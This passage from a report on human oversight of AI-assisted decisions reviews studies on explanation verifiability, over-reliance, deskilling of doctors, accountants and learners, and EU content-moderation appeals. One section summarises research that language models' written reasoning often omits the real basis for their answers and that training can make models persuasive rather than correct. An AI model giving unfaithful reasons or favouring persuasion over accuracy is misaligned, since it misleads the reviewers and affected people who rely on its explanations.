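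Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the remaining three it beat both, but people had done just as well without the explanations.

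This pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. Someone who knew that an explanation had worked might be more likely to class it as verifiable. The maze experiments are better evidence on this point because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered their predictions for the first experiment in advance.

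Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a certain kind of mathematical problem, such as colouring the points of a network with at most three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link. A highlighted route through a maze is also easy to check. If the route crosses no walls, it proves that the exit can be reached, but if it crosses one, another route might still exist.

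Their rule counts against one of the most common kinds of AI explanation, a list of the factors that most influenced the result. For example, a judge might learn that previous arrests raised a defendant's risk score. This describes how the tool works and could help a developer find a fault in it, but it gives the judge no way to check whether this defendant will reoffend.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

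Most of these explanations were highlighted words or lines, but the AI-supplied reasons officials now read are paragraphs of fluent prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested prose explanations on 308 people. Participants answered hard factual questions with help from an invented chatbot, whose replies the researchers had prepared with real AI systems in 2024. The replies varied in whether they were correct, whether they included a supporting explanation, and whether they linked to three sources.

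| What came with the chatbot's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the comparisons down each column matter more. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a safeguard should. When a wrong answer came with both, people agreed with it about as often as when it came with neither. An agency that adds a persuasive paragraph to a list of citations may therefore lose much of the citations' benefit.

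The explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When a wrong answer had no sources, 65% said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question if it came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one.

Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link to a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, those who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The links may explain only part of this difference, because careful people may be more likely to click. Even people who opened a link were usually wrong, although the sources were generally accurate. They still had to find the relevant passage on the web page, whereas the Los Angeles assistant put the passage beside its recommendation.

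Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, alongside population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, so other features of those questions could explain some of the difference. The 70% is still discouraging, because readers could have found the evidence against the answer in the explanation itself, without outside knowledge.

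### When rejecting advice takes effort

If people weigh effort against accuracy, they should accept more of an AI's suggestions when rejecting one takes extra work, as it reportedly does in the Home Office's IPIC tool. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly from an AI, against tables from company reports. Half of them only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one.

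Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The extra work therefore discouraged sound and mistaken objections to a similar extent. An agency that cares equally about both kinds of error would lose nothing by requiring a correction. But if it relies on reviewers mainly to stop wrongful refusals, accepting more wrong suggestions is a real loss that overall accuracy doesn't show.

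The kind of error mattered much more than the form. People caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. The housing office's mistake about the tax refund was of this last type.

A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, which seems to conflict with the maze experiments. The bonus may have been too small and too unlikely to motivate most people, or participants may already have been trying hard. Money can motivate someone to trace a route through a maze, but it does little to help a reader who has misunderstood a rule.

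Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who were enthusiastic about it. Fewer than half of all participants had answered the survey about their attitudes, a week before the task. Those who did not answer it performed much like the enthusiasts, so an agency that hires reviewers without regard to their attitudes should probably not expect them to do as well as the sceptics.

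### Pathologists against the clock

Experts may behave differently from people recruited online. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round they had only ten seconds.

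The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Laboratories also use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for genetic testing, and the method in the study requires at least 25%. In 560 assessments with the AI, the experts followed it in moving their estimate across this minimum 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases but replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

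These harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without the time limit, at 19 each. Time pressure did seem to make them worse, as the average error was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference is only suggestive. Across all the images, though, the experts gave the AI's estimate significantly more weight when they were short of time.

The 38 harmful reversals are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so this figure does not measure how often wrong advice misled the experts. It may also overstate the AI's influence. The experts never did a second round without the AI, and some would have changed sides on a second look anyway, since estimates of this kind vary a good deal.

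Rosbach and colleagues always showed explanations on the screen, so they could not test whether the explanations made the reversals more or less likely. One explanation marked the cells that the AI had detected. An expert could in principle check these marks for mistakes, but nobody can do so for a whole image in ten seconds. Evidence that a reader has no time to check gives no more protection than an unsupported claim, and it may be more reassuring.

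### Reasons that did not produce the decision

An explanation can also fail to describe how the system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the output. Suppose the housing system refuses a claim because past applicants from the same postcode were often refused, but its explanation is that the household's income is too high. Even if the income figure is accurate, the explanation is unfaithful, because the system would have refused the claim at a lower income too.

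*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) summarises research on whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out often omits what determined its answer. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found the same behaviour in commercial models under realistic conditions, without an experimenter trying to provoke it. Barez and colleagues concluded that nobody should treat such reasoning as evidence of how a model works.

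Fok and Weld think faithfulness hardly matters for an individual decision. If the rules and the bank statement justify a refusal, the refusal is correct, whatever happened inside the software. This argument is convincing when the rules determine the answer and the reviewer can check it.

An explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether it gives the real reason for a decision, matters more across many decisions. A system that treats claims from one postcode as suspect could check them more closely for grounds to refuse, and so find valid ones more often. Every tenant refused there would receive a true reason, while tenants elsewhere with the same flaws in their claims would be paid. Nobody could detect this from a single letter, so the office would have to compare outcomes for similar households in different areas. Faithfulness also matters where an official has discretion, because several outcomes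 may be defensible and fairness depends partly on the real motive.

Training can make the problem worse. Developers commonly ask people to compare a language model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. Kim and colleagues point to research showing that people favour longer and more detailed explanations. Raters who can't tell which of two answers is correct will tend to choose the one that reads better. Over many comparisons, the model learns to be convincing, but it learns to be correct only to the extent that raters can tell which answers are correct.

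Relins and Birks also cite experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training or instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An agency that doesn't try to make its software persuasive may avoid some of this loss of accuracy, but its reviewers still can't assume that a well-argued draft is more likely to be right.

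### Is oversight of general-purpose AI incoherent?

Relins and Birks argue that human oversight is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the policing tasks proposed for general-purpose AI. Police are under pressure to use these systems to draft reports, summarise intelligence and sort incoming cases. Relins and Birks accept that an officer can oversee a narrow tool such as a risk score, because the officer knows things about the situation that the tool lacks. But a general-purpose system writes the whole analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. To find a mistake in it, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. In their view, an officer who does this doesn't need the system and loses the time it was meant to save, while one who doesn't can't verify its work.

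The argument depends on checking an analysis taking about as long as producing it. An officer may be perfectly able to do a task and still save hours by not doing it. If a model reports that the 3,112th of 4,000 seized messages names a meeting place, the officer can read that message in seconds. Let *t* be the time needed to do a case from scratch, *c* the time needed to check the AI's draft, and *r* the share of drafts that fail the check, so that someone has to start again. Then:

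**average time per case = c + r × t**

Oversight saves time whenever *c* is less than (1 − *r*) × *t*. If a case takes an hour from scratch (*t*), a check takes ten minutes (*c*) and one draft in five fails (*r*), the average case takes 22 minutes. If the check takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, and the force would be faster without the AI. The formula assumes the check is good enough to catch the errors that matter, since a careless check would appear to save even more time but could miss them.

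Experiments have found tasks on both sides of this line. A highlighted route made large mazes easier to check than to solve, and citations did much the same for long court files in Los Angeles. The small mazes and the logic questions offered no such advantage. What the AI claims makes much of the difference:

| The AI's claim | What a reviewer must do to check it | Quicker than doing the work? |
|---|---|---|
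| Message 3,112 names the meeting place | Read that message and the ones around it | Yes |
| The household's countable income is above the limit | Go through a list of payments, each marked as counted or excluded | Yes, if the draft includes the list |
| Nothing in this interview suggests that a child is at risk | Read or listen to the whole interview | No |
| The witness's account is credible on the whole | Weigh all the evidence again | No |

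An AI's claim that something exists is usually easy to check because the AI can point to it, but a claim that something is absent is much harder to check because the evidence against it could be anywhere. Every summary makes a claim of absence, since it implies that nothing important was left out. Relins and Birks are right to worry about such claims, and summaries are among the main things that police forces want from AI.

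An agency can make some claims of absence easier to check by changing what it asks the system to report. The housing office's letter implied that no exclusion applied to the tenant's income. If the system had to list and classify every payment in March, the reviewer would see a $350 tax refund counted as income. They would still need to know the rule, but wouldn't have to suspect that the total hid a refund. This works for a file of 20 payments, but not for an interview in which any sentence might matter.

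Human supervisors have always approved their colleagues' analyses without repeating them, and few people call that incoherent. Relins and Birks reply that the quality of a colleague's reasoning is at least some guide to the quality of the conclusion, whereas a language model can write convincingly whether or not it is right. This is a good reason not to approve an AI's work just because it is well written. It is a weaker objection when the supervisor checks the cited evidence, because an altered quotation is just as easy to spot whether a person or an AI wrote the paragraph around it.

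Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause all operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have found ways to evaluate it for particular tasks. The pause would cover any product built on a general-purpose model, however narrow its purpose appears. The Los Angeles assistant is evidence against treating all such products alike. It runs on a general-purpose model, but the researchers could measure its mistakes because they had divided the work into questions with definite answers.

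A police force could apply the same test to each use. It could let officers use a model to find messages, as long as they open every message they rely on. If it used the model to summarise interviews about a child's safety, an officer would still have to go through each interview in full, and the force should plan its staffing as if the summaries saved no time.

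## Whether reviewers keep the skill to judge: doctors, accountants and learners

Reading a whole interview protects a child only if the officer can recognise a sign of danger that the model missed. The best-known evidence on whether working with AI erodes such skills comes from medicine, where researchers can compare what the same doctors find before and after they start using AI.

### Colonoscopies in four Polish centres

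During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can scan the video and mark anything that resembles a growth. Specialists judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each procedure determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the system arrived,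 to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 | not given |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 | not given |
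| Procedures that found cancer | 6 | 8 | not given |

At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The true fall in their detection rate could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period. Age alone can't explain the result, although the later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six, and the small change in median age suggests a much smaller drop. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and the fall remained after the researchers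 adjusted for age and sex. Other differences may be hidden, because the reason for the colonoscopy wasn't recorded in more than a third of cases.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busy doctors may withdraw the camera faster and see less. The study has no record of withdrawal times, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission.

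The last column of the table somewhat supports this explanation. Even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had declined and that AI only partly made up for it. But hurried work or patients with fewer adenomas would have produced the same pattern.

Critics such as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also find real skill loss hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per procedure or in advanced adenomas. Adenomas per procedure are weaker evidence than they seem, because the average fell by a fifth, the same proportion as the headline rate. It varies so much between patients, though, that chance could account for the fall. Advanced adenomas did hold steady, so if the doctors became worse at finding anything,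 it was probably the less dangerous growths. Shazia Siddique, a specialist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, notes that cancers and large polyps are easier to see.

Siddique also concludes that the best doctors have the most to lose, because the centres with the highest initial rates declined most. One fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. But a centre with an unusually good three months is likely to do worse in the next three regardless of its equipment, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

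### What later colonoscopy studies found

The Polish study drew several letters to the journal. In one, published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be redirecting their skill. With AI detecting growths, doctors can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall and deciding how to handle what they find. The letter considered this change dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and asked for proper trials.

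A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

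| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than before it was introduced. The results for experienced doctors are precise enough to make a lasting loss of skill as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though a smaller loss would be consistent with both studies. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

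Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be a lapse in vigilance that ends once doctors stop using AI. The choice of measure could also explain some of the difference. The Polish decline was not in advanced adenomas, and a count limited to polyps of five millimetres or more could miss a decline confined to smaller ones.

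A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered more than 4,700 procedures over three years at one centre. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors' unaided results did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in procedures without AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would be a failure of attention while using AI, and it could happen without any loss of skill.

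The evidence that AI causes experienced doctors to lose skill permanently is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It remains plausible that doctors' skills lapse temporarily when they alternate between working with and without AI, as many reviewers of AI recommendations do.

### The accounting firm that forgot its own work

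Few offices have a measure as clear as the adenoma detection rate, so staff can lose skill for years before anyone notices. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that relied on software to manage fixed assets, the buildings, machines and other property that a business keeps for years. The software used fixed rules, not machine learning, to track how each asset lost value and to produce tax and financial reports. One of the researchers, in an account republished by Stuff, says accountants had found these tasks complex and tedious.

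Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which staff and managers grew complacent as they relied on the software. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, to keeping up their own knowledge and to whether the output was right. As their understanding faded, they needed the software more, which gave them even less reason to think about the work. The reports kept appearing, so the loss had no visible effect. The researchers warn that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge such a loss.

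It came to light after a client found errors in reports that the accountants had prepared by hand. The accountants no longer knew enough to correct them, so the firm had to pay the software's supplier to do it. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes what appears to be the same episode. In that account, managers had decided to stop using a fixed-assets program that seemed to work well, and its absence exposed what staff had forgotten.

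The client, who had no part in the review, noticed the errors. If the firm had kept the software and a faulty update had introduced the same errors, the accountants would probably have approved them. Skilled and unskilled reviewers produce identical results as long as the software is right.

The study covers one firm, and the researchers had no test of the accountants' skill from before the software arrived. The firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught the team off guard, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). That is reasonable, since few firms would go back to tracking every asset by hand after one embarrassing episode. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, agrees that organisations must give up obsolete skills to benefit from automation. He thinks the danger arises when workers remain accountable for tasks they no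 longer understand. A housing official who signs refusal letters is in that position by design.

### Which abilities fade first

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and they lose some skills faster than others. Margondai and colleagues summarise research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that pilots' manual skills stayed largely intact. Pilots lost more of the thinking skills they need to keep track of the aircraft's situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Automation also made their minds wander more.

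Reviewing depends almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded. Noticing that a letter doesn't fit the file is more like diagnosing a failed instrument than holding an aircraft level. The comparison has limits, because a pilot must diagnose a fault within seconds, while an official can look up the rule. The aviation evidence is also mixed, since Budzyń and his co-authors, in their reply to the letters, cite a study in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills too.

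Tools do not always erode ability. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. They hypothesize that generative AI might be different because it produces the reasoning as well as doing the sums.

### People who never acquire the skill

A recruit who starts work with AI has no earlier skill to lose. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people to see how learners do after AI help is removed. Some participants practised with an assistant based on GPT-5, which had already been given each problem and would provide the answer on request. The others practised without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants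 could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Task | People analysed | Final problems solved: AI group / others | Final problems skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial exaggerated the effect. The researchers wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but they identified them by their answers during practice, when the AI group could ask for the solution. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the other group lost.

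In the second trial, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other group, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six. Among people with a perfect score on the early test, the AI group still solved fewer problems, 78% against 85%. In the reading trial, the researchers dropped the two worst performers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, and a gap of 11 points remained. AI did seem to reduce what people could do alone, but by less than the first trial implied. The evidence that it made them give up is weaker, because the difference in skipping was not significant in the second trial, the largest of the three.

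People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The group without AI had worked through about a dozen more problems on their own, so the trials mostly measure practice that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and don't know whether the difference lasted even a day.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn, although the two groups had done about equally well on the early test.

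Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers need to check what an AI has written. Participants who asked the AI to explain concepts, or questioned it about its code, learned more than those who had it do the work.

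In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to separate asking for help from ceasing to think. They gave 124 people logic puzzles about putting six objects in order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and cost a small part of the participant's bonus. The researchers charged one group more for help than another.

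Every group got faster with practice. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, though the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was only weak evidence of an effect. Final accuracy was the same in all three groups, but people who had received cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had received none.

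People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help learned more, but the number of times they asked did not predict how much they learned. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. This too is an association, because nobody assigned people to think for longer. Wu and colleagues also found that people's results with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a trainee by AI-assisted work may therefore overestimate the trainee's ability.

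*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) offers a counterexample from medical training. Among six Polish endoscopists, those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. Six doctors are too few to settle anything, but the result has a plausible explanation. An AI that marks a spot on a screen still leaves the trainee to look at it and decide what it is, whereas an assistant that solves a fraction problem leaves the learner nothing to do. Wu and colleagues point to an earlier chess experiment in which the effects of AI also depended on whether it showed players what to do or only where to look. A housing system for new staff could highlight the line on the bank statement and the clause on refunds, and leave the decision to them.

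### What carries over to officials and judges

No published study appears to have measured whether officials or judges lose skill after working with AI, or whether new ones fail to acquire it. For now, any conclusion about government offices therefore rests on analogy with other fields. The year-long trial planned in the Los Angeles court could help fill this gap if it also tests the attorneys without the assistant, before the trial begins and after it ends.

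The analogy is loose because most of these studies measure whether people can do a task, while a reviewer has to judge someone else's reason. A person can lose the first ability and keep much of the second. An accountant who has forgotten how to prepare a depreciation report can still check a machine's price in the report against the invoice. But the accountant may not notice that the software has spread the cost over the wrong number of years, having forgotten the rule that would reveal the error.

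During a colonoscopy, the doctor only has to judge a spot that the AI marks, but has to search the bowel wall when it marks nothing. The Polish study measured how well doctors searched. An official also has to search when checking a claim that something is absent, such as that no exclusion applies to a tenant's income. Officials who can no longer do the original task can't properly judge such a claim. Loss of skill should matter least for reasons that quote their evidence and most for summaries.

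Researchers have rarely tested judgement directly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a small study without a comparison group, asked students and academic staff how sure they were of their answers to mathematical problems and whether they could prove them correct. On the hardest problem, 48% answered correctly. Participants' confidence that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points, and fewer thought they could prove their answer than thought it was right. People who don't know how to test an answer may feel just as certain of it, so asking reviewers whether they still feel competent would reveal little.

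Judges are probably less likely than caseworkers to lose the skill. They hear lawyers argue both sides and handle many kinds of dispute, and fewer than a quarter of the American federal judges surveyed used AI every week. A caseworker who approves drafts for one benefit all day is more like the accountants. The greater risk for courts may be among junior staff, because law clerks learn to test an argument partly by writing drafts, and some will become judges.

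Staff turnover could make a lack of training a bigger problem than forgetting. If the housing office replaces 15% of its staff each year, and new staff only ever approve drafts, then after five years 44% of the staff will have decided claims by hand, and after ten years 20%, even if the veterans forget nothing. By then few people in the office could teach the others.

### Keeping the skill alive

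The remedy doctors propose most often is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling this practice, in routine work or in simulations, and measuring performance with and without AI separately. The measurement may be more valuable than the practice, because an office that records only assisted results can't detect a decline in unaided skill.

The Polish study raises a problem for this remedy. After the AI system arrived, its doctors still did 47% of their procedures without it, yet their unaided results fell. If AI caused that fall, switching it off on some days was not enough to prevent it. Practice may also need feedback, which doctors usually don't get when they miss an adenoma.

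An office can give reviewers feedback by using closed cases whose correct outcome it has established. Suppose each of the housing office's ten reviewers spends 30 minutes a day deciding such a case without AI and then checking the answer. This takes a twelfth of their time, so they can review 825 live cases a day instead of 900. Under the assumptions used earlier, they would catch about 13 errors a day instead of 14. The office would still catch more errors overall if, without practice, the detection rate would fall from 80% to below about 73%. No one has tested how much practice officials need, and half an hour is only an illustration.

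Rotation would move staff between reviewing drafts and deciding live claims themselves. It would give recruits real responsibility before they start approving a machine's work, and keep some staff able to take over if the software failed. But it could expose claimants to more mistakes. If unaided staff err in 6% of cases and the software in 2%, every 100 claims decided by hand produce four extra wrong decisions, unless a colleague checks them. That may be acceptable for a rent claim that the office can reopen, but it would be hard to justify in a cancer clinic where AI clearly improved results. None of the studies described here tested rotation.

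Reviewers could also decide each case before they see the advice. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs of this kind reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Such designs might also preserve skill, since Wu and colleagues found that people who thought for longer before asking for help learned more. The reviewers' first answers would give the office a record of what its staff can do alone, with no extra work to collect it.

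Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice takes extra time, and a reviewer under pressure will type in a guess to reach the advice. An office could require a first decision on a random 5% of each reviewer's cases, and on a much larger share for trainees, but it would have to lower their quotas to match. Rinta-Kahila observes that organisations judged on quarterly or annual targets favour whatever improves efficiency now, and that at the accounting firm worries about expertise seemed abstract until the errors appeared. Practice time produces no letters, so a short-staffed manager is likely to cut it first unless the office also reports how well its reviewers decide without help.

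## Citizens who receive the reasons: content moderation in the European Union

Reviewers can lose the skill to judge other people's cases, but the people in those cases start with knowledge of the facts and a reason to object. The tenant who was refused rent support, for example, knew where the $350 came from. European Union law relies on this kind of knowledge to check the decisions of online platforms. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a platform that restricts a post must tell the person who wrote it why and offer a way to appeal. Software makes many of these decisions alone, and the statement it sends is an AI-supplied reason.

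### From a removed photograph to an outside ruling

In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes disputed Facebook's removal of a picture, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. The picture showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. The centre, an independent body certified to settle such disputes, looked at the photograph and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

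The Act sets out the steps that can lead to such a ruling:

1. A platform restricts a post or an account, for example by removing it or showing it to fewer people.
2. The platform sends the user a statement of reasons.
3. It files a copy, without personal details, in a public database.
4. The user can complain to the platform, which must reconsider. Qualified staff must supervise this second decision, and software alone can't make it.
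5. The user can take the dispute to a certified outside body. Its ruling does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith.

People who report a post that the platform then leaves up can also appeal, as the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* explains.

According to *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), a statement must say what the platform did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automation to find the post or decide on it, and how the user can appeal. The photographer could compare such a statement with the picture and the rule, but a reader of the database could not, because the public copy leaves out the post. The public copy might show that Facebook had removed an image for nudity, but not the blurring that settled the case. Platforms also don't have to report the language of a post, so nobody can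 use the database to find out whether they judge Slovak posts less accurately than French ones.

Some reasons are too vague for even the person who posted the content to check. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that platforms mostly cited a breach of their terms without naming the exact provision. In the public database, the most common violation is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

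### Twenty-one million statements a day

The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reports 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms, including marketplaces, over six months, or about 21 million a day. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

The front page gives no matching count of human moderators. The largest platforms describe their moderation teams in separate reports, which they must publish twice a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Those figures also need to be read carefully, since X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

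By a rough calculation, the platforms would need about 20,000 full-time moderators to spend 30 seconds on each decision not marked as fully automated. They would need about 280,000 to give every decision, including the fully automated ones, the four minutes that the housing office's careful reviewers took.

The 43% figure also depends on how platforms choose to label their decisions. Trujillo and colleagues examined all 630 million statements that eight large social networks filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but made practically all of them on the day the post appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible. The true share of automated decisions is therefore probably higher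 than 43%.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. It also reports that in the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

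Users don't choose at random which decisions to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show that platforms get three decisions in ten wrong. The blogger Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calls it the closest thing the Act provides to a self-graded error rate.

Suppose a platform restricts a million posts, users appeal 60,000 of these restrictions, and the platform reverses 18,000 of those, or 30%. Assume for now that it judges every appeal correctly. The table shows three situations that would produce these figures.

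| Who appeals | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions appealed | Correct decisions appealed | Wrong decisions left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone with a good case | 20,000 (2%) | 18,000 | 42,000 | 2,000 |
| All users equally often | 300,000 (30%) | 18,000 | 42,000 | 282,000 |
| Spammers more often than wronged users | 500,000 (50%) | 18,000 | 42,000 | 482,000 |

The appeals show only that at least 18,000 of the million decisions were wrong and at least 42,000 were right, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 95.8%. Even these limits are uncertain because platforms also misjudge some appeals.

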